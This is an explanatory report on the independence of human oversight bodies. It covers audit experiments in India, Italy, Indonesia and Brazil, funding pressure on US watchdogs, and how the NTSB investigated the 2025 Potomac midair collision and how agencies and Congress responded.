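The best evidence on choosing and paying overseers comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. From 1996, plants with high pollution potential had to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can hardly have been taking all the measurements.

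Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. Their two-year experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. A lottery left 240 of them under the old system and moved 233 to a new one with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
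2. A common pool, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end, the colleges also took repeat measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare reported pollution with true pollution in both groups.

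Under the old system, the reports were largely false. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Most of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention.

| | Plant chose and paid | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
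| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to repeat measurements | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Average under-reporting, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

*"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. In the last two rows, the figures for the new system come from subtracting the effects that Duflo and colleagues estimated.*

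The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported higher pollution at plants in the new system. So the improvement can't just be due to more honest firms signing up.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Almost all of the fall was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports changed behaviour where plants had reason to fear the consequences. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit.

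The result for emissions is less certain than the result for reporting. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations. Capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and, very tentatively, that its benefit was $7,300.

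### Which part of the package worked

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Testing each one separately would have needed many more plants. Some of the changes would probably have failed alone. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no checks can keep the extra money without doing a better audit, and one who faces checks but still depends on plants for work has a reason to stay lenient.

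When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations in the new system relative to the old one. This suggests that the bonus had an effect of its own, but it started for all the auditors at once, so another change at the same time could be responsible. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old system if a college had recently checked their work there.

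Stronger evidence on selection comes from Italy, where mayors used to choose the professional auditors who reviewed their towns' budgets. A 2011 reform replaced the mayor's choice with a lottery. Each town switched when its current auditor's three-year term ended, between 2012 and 2015, so the timing was unrelated to the town's finances. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) uses this timing to compare towns that had already switched with towns that hadn't yet. The reform did not include the repeat measurements or accuracy bonuses used in Gujarat.

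Before the reform, 31% of auditors lived in the town they audited, 57% won a second term, and 7% shared a surname with a local politician. Afterwards, all three figures were about 1% or less. Towns' net budget surpluses rose by 8% and their debt repayments by 9%, without spending cuts, mainly because towns collected over 20% more property tax. The extra tax came from a larger tax base, not higher rates, and the gains were larger in towns with more undeclared housing. It therefore seems that mayors had been tolerating tax evasion and that the auditors they chose had let them.

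These results concern budgets, so they do not directly measure how many problems the auditors found. Besides changing who chose the auditors, the reform ended reappointment, set minimum experience requirements and brought in thousands of new auditors. The new auditors do not fully explain the effect, because it also appeared in larger towns, where only existing auditors could serve. The effect was stronger where the outgoing auditor had been in a first term and could have hoped for a second, which suggests that wanting to be rehired had made auditors lenient.

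A lottery may also select an independent auditor who knows little about the place, and in a later version of the study, Vannutelli found that the gains increased with the auditor's expertise. A lottery among qualified people would reduce this problem but not the political opposition to random selection. In December 2019, Italy's large municipalities won back the right to choose the heads of their audit committees.

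### What a larger budget buys

More money would not have helped much under Gujarat's old system, since plants would have bought more false reports. An experiment in Indonesia tested extra auditing where the people being audited neither chose nor paid the auditors. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) studied 608 villages in Java that were each about to surface a dirt road with government money. The projects cost about $8,900 on average, and each normally had about a 4% chance of being audited by the central government's audit agency. Before construction began, Olken told 283 randomly selected villages that they were certain to be audited and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting.

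He measured theft independently of the auditors. Engineers dug ten holes in each finished road to estimate how much sand, rock and gravel it contained, and surveyors asked about local prices and wages. He used this information to estimate what the road had cost, and counted the difference between that estimate and the spending in the village's accounts as missing. Since some sand blows away even when nobody steals any, he also built four short test roads to find out how much material normally disappears.

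Missing spending on the roads was 19.2% in villages expecting an audit and 27.7% in the others. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, though his estimates range from about five to nine depending on the statistical method and on whether they include extras such as culverts. The threat of an audit seems to have been enough, because villages that had already had one during construction did no better than those still waiting for theirs. In the working-paper version of *Monitoring Corruption*, he calculated that the reduction more than justified the cost of the audits.

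Still, a 25-fold increase in the chance of an audit reduced missing spending by less than a third. The later steps in the detection chain were weak. Auditors found something wrong in 90% of the villages they visited, but mostly missing receipts or skipped tendering procedures, which rarely prove theft. Prosecutions of village officials were rare. Where the village head faced an election within two years, missing spending fell to about 6%, presumably because he could lose his job over a bad audit. Officials also adapted by giving more of the paid work to their relatives, which the auditors did not check.

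A larger budget therefore pays for more investigation, but its value depends on whether the overseer can prove what it finds and whether anyone acts on it. For the same reason, hiring alone might not fix understaffed inspector general offices in the United States, where weaker evidence suggests that politics does more harm when these offices are short of staff.

### Budgets as a means of control

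The NTSB's staff fell 6.5%, from 445 employees in fiscal 2024 to 416 on September 30, 2025, even though its annual appropriation had risen from $129.3 million in fiscal 2023 to $145 million in fiscal 2025. The NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) attributes the loss to retirements, other departures and the federal hiring freeze, from which the board had won some exemptions. The board expected to lose more people in fiscal 2026.

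For fiscal 2027, the president asked Congress for enough money to bring the board back to a staff of 445, along with $42 million to move its headquarters. The board warned that it would have to cut safety staff significantly if it had to pay for the move itself. An administration can thus shrink an accident board through hiring rules even while Congress gives it more money, though none of this looks like retaliation for an unwelcome finding.

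The White House has been more direct with the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial chemical accidents on a budget of $14 million. President Trump's budgets have repeatedly proposed closing it. The fiscal 2026 proposal would have begun the closure before that year started, according to AIHA's *Budget Proposal Would Eliminate CSB, Begin Closure This Fiscal Year* (2025). Congress refused and gave the board its $14 million in January 2026, in a package that passed the House 397 to 28 and the Senate 82 to 15. This was the fifth such request Congress had declined, according to Safety+Health's *Congress approves bill that includes Chemical Safety Board funding* (2026).

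The sixth followed within months, when the Chemical Safety Board's *Budget Request FY 2027* proposed a budget of $0. House Republicans' first draft for that year offered $8 million, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, but the bill the committee reported on June 5, 2026 kept funding unchanged (Congressional Research Service, *Interior, Environment, and Related Agencies*, 2026). Ten days earlier, a chemical storage tank failure in Longview, Washington, had killed 11 people (Ludwig, *Trump Moved to Eliminate Chemical Safety Board Before Deadly Spill Killed 11*, 2026). The deaths may or may not have influenced the committee. By August, the House and Senate had passed different stopgap bills, both of which would continue funding at 2026 levels into December.

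Chemistry World's *Congress rescues industry watchdog earmarked for closure by Trump administration* reports that the administration argues the board duplicates work that the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator could do. Both agencies have people who can investigate a chemical accident, though their own rules or inspections may have failed before it. Giving them the job would save $14 million, but the investigators would no longer be independent of the regulators. Congress has protected the board so far, but a yearly threat of closure must make it harder to recruit investigators for inquiries that may take years.

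The third case involves money that was already in the bank. CIGIE, the council that coordinates the inspectors general, trains them, looks into complaints against them and hosts many of their websites. CIGIE's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* set out a $22.5 million budget, of which all but $1.85 million would come from training fees and charges on the 72 inspectors general's offices. This resembles the common pool in Gujarat, since no single agency could punish the council by withdrawing its share. But the council can't spend the money until the White House budget office releases it.

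In late September 2025, the budget office told the council it would not release its money for the new fiscal year. Garcia and Raskin (2025), two senior House Democrats, put the amount withheld at at least $28 million. The council's website went down, along with Oversight.gov, the shared library of inspectors general's reports, and the sites of dozens of individual offices. The decision therefore interfered with the last step of the detection chain even for inspectors general whose own budgets were intact. A budget office spokesperson explained the decision by saying that inspectors general had become "corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public" (MeriTalk, *Trump administration halts funding for federal watchdog council*).

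Two Republican senators, Collins and Grassley (2025), asked the budget office to reverse the decision. In November it released nearly $4.3 million, enough to last until January 30, 2026, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). That is close to what the council had planned to spend in those weeks. The short duration was a bigger problem than the amount, because the council would soon need the budget office's permission again. A lawsuit followed in December. The complaint, which the campaign group CREW (2025) published, accuses the budget office of targeting all inspectors general by defunding the body that serves them.

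The dispute has since moved from the council's funding to whether it should exist. In June 2026, GAO found that the council had often missed requirements when it investigated allegations of misconduct against inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Who watches the watchdogs?*). House Republicans cited this finding in July when they proposed abolishing the council (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*). The House Oversight Committee advanced the bill in September, and American Oversight objects that it would let the White House oversee inspectors general instead (*Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability*, 2026). The criticism of the council is fair, but the bill would give its oversight role to the president, whose agencies the inspectors general investigate.

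### Why companies may pay their financial auditors

People who defend letting the overseen pay their overseers can point to financial auditing, where companies worldwide pay the firms that check their accounts. Investors rely on those accounts, which they wouldn't do if such payment always made audits unreliable. The audited party hired the auditor in every audit market that Duflo and colleagues knew of. Drug companies likewise pay the commercial boards that review their trials.

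In the United States, companies pay their own auditors, but rules are meant to limit the influence this gives them. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a nonprofit body that decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The Act also limits the other services that auditors can sell to the same clients, since a firm that earns more from consulting than from the audit has more to lose by offending the managers. A committee of independent directors must hire the auditor, so the executives who prepare the accounts don't formally choose who checks them.

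Reputation also helps. Investors want accounts they can believe, so a company benefits from hiring an auditor known to be strict, whereas a Gujarat plant mostly needed a report for the regulator. A few large firms dominate the audit market, and each would risk losing many clients by covering up for one. Duflo and colleagues accept this argument but note that, in recent American history, even very concentrated markets have not kept reporting reliable without regulation. They cite a study comparing a credit rating agency that charges the companies it rates with one that charges investors. The two agencies' ratings of the same companies differed more when the first agency probably had more business at stake.

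Congress also left out one of the stronger safeguards, a rule requiring companies to change audit firms periodically, although three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified for it. Frequent rotation is expensive because a new firm has to learn a client's books from scratch, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning financial auditors for longer than a year at a time.

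Before the experiment, Gujarat had some of these protections on paper. The regulator certified auditors, could strike them off for false reports, and barred any firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. But it gave most audit reports only a cursory review, and nobody routinely went back to the plants to repeat the measurements.

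## Accident investigation boards and the separation of safety findings from blame

Crash investigators face a problem with witnesses similar to the one in Gujarat, where factories hid their pollution partly because an accurate reading could get them closed. A mechanic who fitted the wrong bolt may be the only person who knows it, and she has little reason to say so if she will lose her licence or get her employer sued. Aviation addresses this by separating the inquiry into what happened from any proceeding about who should pay or be punished.

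The rule comes from Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international civil aviation. Investigators work only to prevent future accidents, and "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability", in the words of the annex that SKYbrary's *Introduction to Accident Investigation* (2023) quotes. Governments may still prosecute people and victims may still sue. But those proceedings must be separate from the safety investigation, according to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015). (ICAO is the United Nations agency for civil aviation.)

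Annex 13 also makes it somewhat harder for a government to bury an embarrassing result. Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that a country that lost many citizens in a crash abroad can appoint an expert, who is entitled to visit the scene and receive the final report. This check is modest because the expert sees only the factual information that the investigating country releases.

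A report that assigns no legal blame can still be harsh. The NTSB names the organisations and crews whose failures caused an accident, and newspapers then blame them. But the board can't fine anyone or award damages.

### Why Congress took the board out of the transport department

Congress created the NTSB in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation, which also contained the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that writes airline safety rules and runs air traffic control. *Reauthorization of the National Transportation Safety Board* (Elias, 2006) explains that after the board was separated from the department in 1974, it could criticise the department's rules and oversight without the public suspecting a conflict of interest. No more than three of the board's five members may belong to the same political party, and at least three must have technical qualifications.

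The board gained independence from the FAA but no authority over it. There is a good case for this arrangement, because an agency focused only on accidents may overlook the drawbacks of preventing them. For example, the board wanted airlines to put children under two in safety seats, but the FAA objected that having to buy an extra ticket would lead some families to drive, which is more dangerous. A board that wrote the rules would also eventually have to investigate a crash that its own rules had helped to cause.

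By 2006, the board had issued more than 12,000 recommendations, and about 83% had led to acceptable improvements, according to Elias. That is a high rate for an agency that can't compel anyone to follow its advice. But the figure includes minor recommendations along with major ones, and some of the improvements took many years.

### From the wreckage to the recommendations

After a major accident, the board sends a "go-team" of investigators, who set up a command post near the site. At an organisational meeting, they decide which outside organisations will take part and divide the work among specialist groups. For the collision near Washington's Reagan Airport in January 2025, the board formed 13 groups, on subjects such as aircraft systems, air traffic control and human performance, according to *Preventing the Next Tragedy* (Francis, 2026).

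Investigators also have to secure the evidence. Annex 13 makes the country where the aircraft crashed responsible for protecting the wreckage and keeping it in custody. In Washington, most of the wreckage lay in the Potomac River, and the board supervised its recovery. Custody matters because anyone who holds a part can lose it. A United Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in Colorado Springs in 1991, killing 25 people. Key parts of its rudder system disappeared while Boeing and United were examining it, and turned up months later at a United facility in San Francisco, according to Salon's *Crash course in ethics* (1999). The board considered the loss an honest mistake.

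The board relies heavily on outside experts. Under its "party system", it invites organisations with technical knowledge, including those whose products or staff may have caused the crash, to help gather the facts. The parties to the Washington investigation included the airline, the helicopter's manufacturer, the FAA, the Army, and the controllers' and pilots' unions (NTSB, *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*). Jim Hall, who chaired the board in the 1990s, doubted that an agency of about 400 people could finish its investigations on time without such help (*Remarks of Jim Hall, Chairman*).

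Several rules limit what the parties can do with this access:

- The board excludes plaintiffs, lawyers and insurers, according to slides that the National Academies published.
- The parties' lawyers and press staff may not attend the investigators' evening progress meetings.
- Each representative signs a form certifying that he is there to assist the investigation and not to prepare for litigation. On the same NTSB form, he also certifies that his organisation will not later claim legal privilege over information it receives through the investigation.
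- The parties help to establish the facts, but only the board decides what those facts mean.

The board can hold a public hearing while an investigation continues. In the Washington case, the hearing lasted three days in the summer of 2025. The board also put more than 19,000 pages of evidence in a public docket (NTSB 2026), so outsiders could check its reasoning.

Finally, the members meet in public to vote on the findings, the probable cause and the recommendations. They can issue warnings before then. Six weeks after the Washington collision, the board urged the FAA to keep helicopters off part of their route along the Potomac whenever planes were using the runway approach that crossed it.

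### What the board found over the Potomac

On the evening of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk on a training flight was following that route south while an American Airlines jet turned to land at Reagan Airport. They collided about 278 feet above sea level, killing all 64 people on the jet and the three soldiers in the helicopter. A year later, the board adopted 74 findings and 50 recommendations, including 33 to the FAA and eight to the Army.

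The recorders supplied evidence that interviews alone could not have. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, Homendy's (2026) testimony to Congress as the board's chairwoman, sets out the sequence. About two minutes before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that a jet was "circling" to a different runway, and he later told them to pass behind it. But the helicopter's cockpit recording showed that the word "circling" never reached them, and that a 0.8-second press of a microphone button in the helicopter blocked most of the later instruction. The crew had twice said they could see the jet, so the controller had some reason to think they understood.

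The tower was below its staffing target, but it had enough people on duty for one controller to handle helicopters and another to handle planes, so the board also rejected understaffing as an explanation. A supervisor had left the two jobs combined, and in the last minutes one controller was responsible for up to 12 aircraft.

The FAA bore much of the responsibility. The probable cause lists first its decision to place a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path and its failure to review the route regularly or act on warnings (NTSB, *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*). After a near miss at the same place in 2013, a working group recommended moving or removing the route, but the FAA declined. Investigators found thousands of earlier occasions when helicopters and airliners had come unsafely close near the airport (Versprille,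 2026, *NTSB Cites 'Systemic' Flaws in Deadly D.C. Mid-Air Collision*).

The helicopter was flying above the route's maximum altitude, and the Army had not made its pilots aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be. Such excursions were routine, but the Army's safety staff hadn't noticed them because the Army did not monitor flight data from helicopters near major airports, according to NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026).

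The board could name the FAA's failures bluntly because it no longer belonged to the same department as the FAA. But much of the evidence had existed for years before the crash. The board had also already recommended ADS-B In, equipment that shows pilots where nearby aircraft are. In the board's simulations, it would have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before the collision and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The investigation did well at obtaining, recognising and reporting the evidence, the last three steps of the detection chain, but nobody had looked hard enough before the crash.

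### How the agencies and Congress responded

The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport soon after the collision but resisted some of the broader changes. In September 2026, the board judged 11 of the agency's 33 responses to its safety recommendations "unacceptable" (Shepardson (2026), in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*). The FAA had not agreed to require ADS-B In. It had finished reviewing helicopter routes in four cities and was reviewing six more (Ryan (2026), in *NTSB: Third of FAA DCA Safety Responses ‘Unacceptable’*).

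Congress went further, but slowly. The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025, and the House passed the ALERT Act in April 2026. The board had refused to support the first version of the House bill. Homendy, Graham and colleagues (2026) told the committee leaders in a public letter that many key provisions fell short of the board's recommendations. The committees met with the board and revised the text, and within a month the board said the new version would address its recommendations (NTSB's *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026)).

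On December 7, 2026, leaders of both chambers of Congress announced a compromise aviation safety bill. They expected to attach it to a large year-end package, but neither chamber had yet voted on it, according to the Associated Press's *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). The bill sets a 2031 deadline for ADS-B In, according to Blair's *Congressional leaders reach bipartisan aviation safety deal following deadly 2025 crash* (2026). The Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026) describes its other main terms.

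| What the board wanted | FAA action | Compromise bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safer helicopter routes | Restrictions near Reagan Airport; reviews finished in four cities and under way in six | Safety reviews at airports across the country |
| ADS-B In for aircraft in busy airspace | No commitment | Required by 2031, except on special high-security missions |
| Military aircraft that broadcast their position | Not the FAA's decision alone | Ends the exemption for routine and proficiency flights |
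| An independent review of the FAA's safety culture | Not the FAA's decision alone | An expert panel on the FAA's safety management |

*Position on December 7, 2026.*

The response shows that a board without regulatory power can shape a law in detail, but it is weaker evidence that the board can do so on its own. Victims' families repeatedly went to the Capitol to press for the bill, and the board's earlier advice on ADS-B In had achieved nothing without a disaster to prompt action. In November, a National Academies report warned of continued safety risks at the airport, according to *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA* (Ryan, 2026).

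### Experts with an interest in the answer

The party system gives potential defendants a role in finding out what went wrong. The investigation of TWA Flight 800, which exploded off New York in 1996 and killed all 230 people aboard, showed its risks. Investigators wanted to know whether air-conditioning equipment could have heated the fuel tank and produced flammable vapour. Boeing told the board that it had no studies on the question, but it had one. The study came out only after three years, a freedom of information request, and efforts by a Senate subcommittee chairman and Congress's audit agency. Boeing blamed a misunderstanding between its civilian and military divisions.

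Hall commissioned a $400,000 study of the board from the research organisation RAND. In *Safety in the Skies*, Lebow, Sarsfield and colleagues (2000) concluded that the party system worked well under most circumstances, despite conflicts of interest that could damage an investigation or appear to. They also saw the board's poor training, equipment and facilities, and its weak control of information, as a serious threat. According to Salon, early results that Lebow gave Congress showed staff working 52 hours a week, compared with an industry average of 42. Of the most experienced employees, 40% said they were getting no training.

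An overworked investigator without recent training has to rely more on the manufacturer's engineers and is less able to tell when they have left something out. Lebow wanted the board to keep the party system but draw more on experts from the Air Force, NASA and universities.

Hall had defended the system the month before the study appeared, saying that it "creates a healthy tension among the parties". His best example also involved Boeing, which had found in its own tests that the 737's rudder could jam and told the board, although the repairs cost well over $100 million. Norman Mineta, who had chaired the House aviation subcommittee, argued that the parties' conflicting interests kept them honest, because an airline will challenge a manufacturer that tries to blame the pilots.

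Mineta's argument works for evidence that all the parties can see. But rivalry can't expose a document that only one party knows about, like Boeing's study, nor does it help when the parties have the same reason to delay. Boeing and United once found a 737 with rudder problems and did not tell the board until they had run their own tests. Doug Herlihy, a former NTSB investigator, told Salon that he had met deliberate delays or misleading statements from parties "all the time". He was in private practice by then, and nobody has counted how often it happens. In 2006, Elias still listed the board's heavy reliance on experts with a stake in the outcome as a possible issue for Congress.

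The Washington investigation is more reassuring. The FAA and the Army were both parties to it, and the board named both in its statement of probable cause. But recordings and radar tracks supplied much of the crucial evidence, so the board depended less on the FAA's and the Army's candour than it had on Boeing's.

### Whether the legal shield is liability cover

Chapter 11 of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of a board report as evidence in a civil suit for damages. A widow suing an airline therefore can't show the jury the board's conclusion that the airline caused the crash. This rule may initially look like liability cover, since it protects companies from the most authoritative account of what they did wrong.

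The bar covers only the board's own report, including its findings and probable cause. Lawyers can use the factual reports that individual investigators write, along with maintenance records, e-mails and witnesses they find themselves. Investigators can testify about what they observed but can't give their opinion on the cause. Salon slightly overstated this in saying that lawyers could use everything except the probable cause, because the board's other findings are also barred.

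The shield also differs from liability cover because the company can't use the report in court either. An employer accused of harassment can cite its complaints procedure in its defense, but an airline can't show a jury a report that cleared it. The board also publishes its account of the failure for passengers, regulators and legislators to read. The US government has admitted liability for the Washington collision, according to AeroXplorer's *100% Preventable*, even though no plaintiff could have used the board's report against it.

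One reasonable argument for keeping the report from juries is that they might treat an official conclusion as the verdict. The board names the *probable* cause, without the cross-examination that a trial would allow. Even Terry O'Reilly, a lawyer for victims' families and a fierce critic of the board's methods, accepted this argument. But the rule means that families have to hire experts to prove what the board has already established.

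Unequal access to evidence during the investigation is closer to liability cover than the bar on using the report in court. Companies that take part learn what the evidence shows while victims' families wait for the docket. Herlihy thought that these parties prepared for litigation while they served, regardless of what they had signed. Lebow opposed giving the families' experts a place in the investigation, partly because she feared that lawyers would rush to sign up clients. Publishing the evidence earlier would reduce the imbalance without turning the investigation into a trial.

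It is less clear how much the shield encourages people to talk. *Accident Investigators Are the Guardians of Public Safety*, in *Air and Space Law*, attributes investigators' access to crucial evidence to the no-blame principle and their independence. This is plausible, but Boeing had the same legal protection when it withheld the fuel tank study as when it reported the rudder fault. The people protected by such rules also don't always trust them. After EgyptAir Flight 990 crashed in 1999, Hall asked for video recorders in cockpits (*NTSB Chairman Hall Testifies on EgyptAir Crash Investigation*, USIS Washington File, 2000). Pilots' unions opposed them, fearing that the images could be misused despite the legal protections. No study cited here compares similar investigations with and without the shield, so the evidence for the shield is much weaker than the evidence from Gujarat and Italy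 on who should choose the auditor.

### Why crashes suit this kind of inquiry

Accident boards owe part of their success to the kind of failure they investigate. An airliner crash is impossible to hide, so somebody always investigates it. Even in aviation, crashes of smaller aircraft get less attention. The US National Transportation Safety Board estimated that its field investigators travelled to only 62% of fatal American plane crashes in 2005, down from 75% in 2001. The board said it was choosing the crashes most likely to reveal new safety problems, but it is hard to judge which those are without visiting the site.

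Major crashes are also rare enough that many specialists can spend a year on each one. In the late 1990s, the board's aviation office had about 130 people to investigate more than 2,000 accidents a year, or about 15 per person. Most involved small private planes and needed far less work. If the United States had a disaster like the Washington collision every week, the board could not investigate each one with 13 groups and a three-day hearing.

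Finally, aircraft carry recorders, which store evidence before anyone knows there will be an investigation, so an airline can't decide after a crash which of the pilots' words to preserve. But a recorder captures only what its designers thought to include. Lebow warned in 1999 that faults in interconnected electronic systems might leave no trace, unlike a severed cable.

Many other harms are gradual or disputed, or leave no such record. Legislators who want a similar board for AI incidents would have to decide in advance which events it must investigate and what AI systems must record.

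## Duties to publish findings and to answer them

After the 2025 Washington collision, the NTSB put its evidence and recommendations online, and the FAA had to answer the recommendations, although the board found a third of the answers unacceptable. Most oversight bodies work with far less publicity. An investigator can obtain the records, resist pressure and reach the right conclusion, but still change nothing if the official her report criticises has the only copy.

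### Permission, duty, redaction and reply

People who call for "transparency" may want any of four rules. Permission to publish lets an overseer release her findings without the organisation's consent. A duty to publish requires her to release them. Redaction rules set out who may black out passages and on what grounds. A duty to reply requires the organisation to say what it will do about each recommendation.

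An overseer who is allowed but not required to publish can trade her silence for cooperation or a better job. If the overseen organisation controls the redactions, it can satisfy a duty to publish by releasing a report with the findings removed. If the organisation has no duty to reply to the findings, it can wait for journalists to lose interest.

| Body | Publication | What the public may not see | Who must answer |
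|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Must post recommendations within three days and report to Congress twice a year | Legally secret or classified material, open criminal cases | Agency head, within six months |
| NTSB | Must publish recommendations and the transport secretary's replies; also opens a public docket of evidence | Some evidence, such as cockpit audio | Transport secretary, within 90 days |
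| Institutional review board | No general duty; minutes are normally private | Usually everything | Researchers, who need its approval |
| Ethics council | Whatever its charter says | Whatever the company withholds | Nobody, unless the charter says so |

Review boards must keep minutes that federal inspectors can read, but outsiders rarely see them. The public learned that Coast IRB had called a fictitious device "probably very safe" only because GAO had invented the device and told Congress what the board did. Some of this privacy is justified, since a protocol may contain trade secrets. But it also prevents a volunteer from finding out whether the board that approved her trial is careful.

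### What inspectors general must disclose

Title 5 of the U.S. Code gives inspectors general several ways to report findings outside the agency. An inspector general must post each final recommendation on her website within three days of sending it to the agency's head. Her twice-yearly report to Congress must describe significant problems, unfinished recommendations and any attempt by the agency to interfere with her work. She gives the report to the agency's head, who has 30 days to send it to Congress. He may attach comments, but the law gives him no right to edit it.

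When an inspector general finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, she reports it to the agency head immediately, and he must forward her report to Congress within seven days. This "seven-day letter" need not be public. It works because the agency head can't later claim ignorance, and somebody he doesn't control also knows about the problem.

An inspector general must also describe to Congress every audit, inspection or evaluation that she closed without telling the public, and every such investigation of a senior employee. This makes it harder to bury a finished review. The rule would probably not have caught Charles Edwards, the acting inspector general whom a Senate subcommittee accused of editing and delaying reports, because a delayed review is still open and an edited one is public. A 2022 rule requires a removed inspector general's temporary replacement to send Congress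 a list of the office's unfinished work within 15 days of the removal, so that Congress can notice if the replacement drops an inquiry.

### Who has to answer

Agency heads have six months to decide how to respond to an inspector general's audit recommendations and 12 months from the report to finish acting on that decision. If they miss the second deadline, the inspector general must list the matter in every twice-yearly report until the action is complete. This requirement is weak because a decision by managers that no action is necessary counts as "final action". A 2010 law is stricter with five financial agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Their heads must either address each deficiency or certify to both houses of Congress that no action is needed.

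*Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the transportation secretary to answer each recommendation the National Transportation Safety Board sends him. He must say whether he will adopt it in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable for what he accepts and reasons for what he rejects. The board must put each recommendation and reply in a free online database. The duty to reply doesn't bind airlines, manufacturers or the Army, although the board sends them recommendations too.

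In July 2026, the Department of Transportation (2026) ordered its agencies to answer urgent recommendations within 30 days and meet the board at least quarterly. The statute lets the secretary "refuse" a recommendation, but the order tells agencies to "identify barriers" to adopting it. The statute still applies, and explaining the barriers may well be more useful than a flat refusal. But somebody has to defend a refusal, and citing barriers instead can make it sound as if nobody made a decision.

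### Brazil's audit lottery

The best evidence on the effects of publishing findings comes from Brazil. In 2003, the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Officials held the draw in public, with journalists and political parties watching. Ten to 15 auditors then spent about ten days in each place, inspecting accounts and construction projects and hearing residents' complaints. The audit office put a summary online, gave it to the media and sent the report to prosecutors and the local legislature.

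*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) covers 373 municipalities whose mayors could seek re-election in October 2004. The audit reports came out before the election in 205 of them and after it in 168. Because the auditors eventually visited all of them, the researchers could compare mayors with the same number of corruption violations, such as rigged tenders or inflated invoices, by whether voters had the report before the election.

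Across all mayors, re-election rates were 3.6 percentage points lower with early release, a difference well within the margin of error. This would make sense if voters already assumed some corruption, because a report could then be better or worse than they had feared. Early release lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 points when auditors had found two violations, and by almost 14 when they had found three. In Viçosa, a mayor with a bad report lost by 200 votes after his opponent displayed it on a large television screen downtown.

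Publication also helped honest mayors. In municipalities with a local radio station, a report showing no corruption raised the mayor's chance of re-election by 17 percentage points. An organisation with little to hide can therefore benefit from an overseer that publishes its findings.

Voters probably did punish corrupt mayors, but the size of the effect depends on how one treats a few very corrupt municipalities. Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations, and is significant only at the 10% level. When they include all 373 municipalities and assume that each extra violation has the same effect, the estimate falls by almost half and could easily be due to chance. A more flexible version with all 373 shows a significant drop of about 18 points at three violations.

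Voting out a mayor doesn't necessarily make the next one steal less. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) tested whether audits reduced later corruption. By February 2015, auditors had visited 1,949 municipalities, some more than once. Using lottery rounds between 2006 and 2013, the researchers compared municipalities facing a repeat audit with those facing their first. A lottery had decided which municipalities were audited earlier, so the difference in corruption between the two groups shows the effect of the earlier audit.

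Auditors found about 8% less corruption in municipalities they had audited before. Ordinary mismanagement, such as badly completed paperwork, did not change. An audit also made a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction about 20% more likely, although such cases stayed rare. The increase occurred mainly in municipalities with their own court district.

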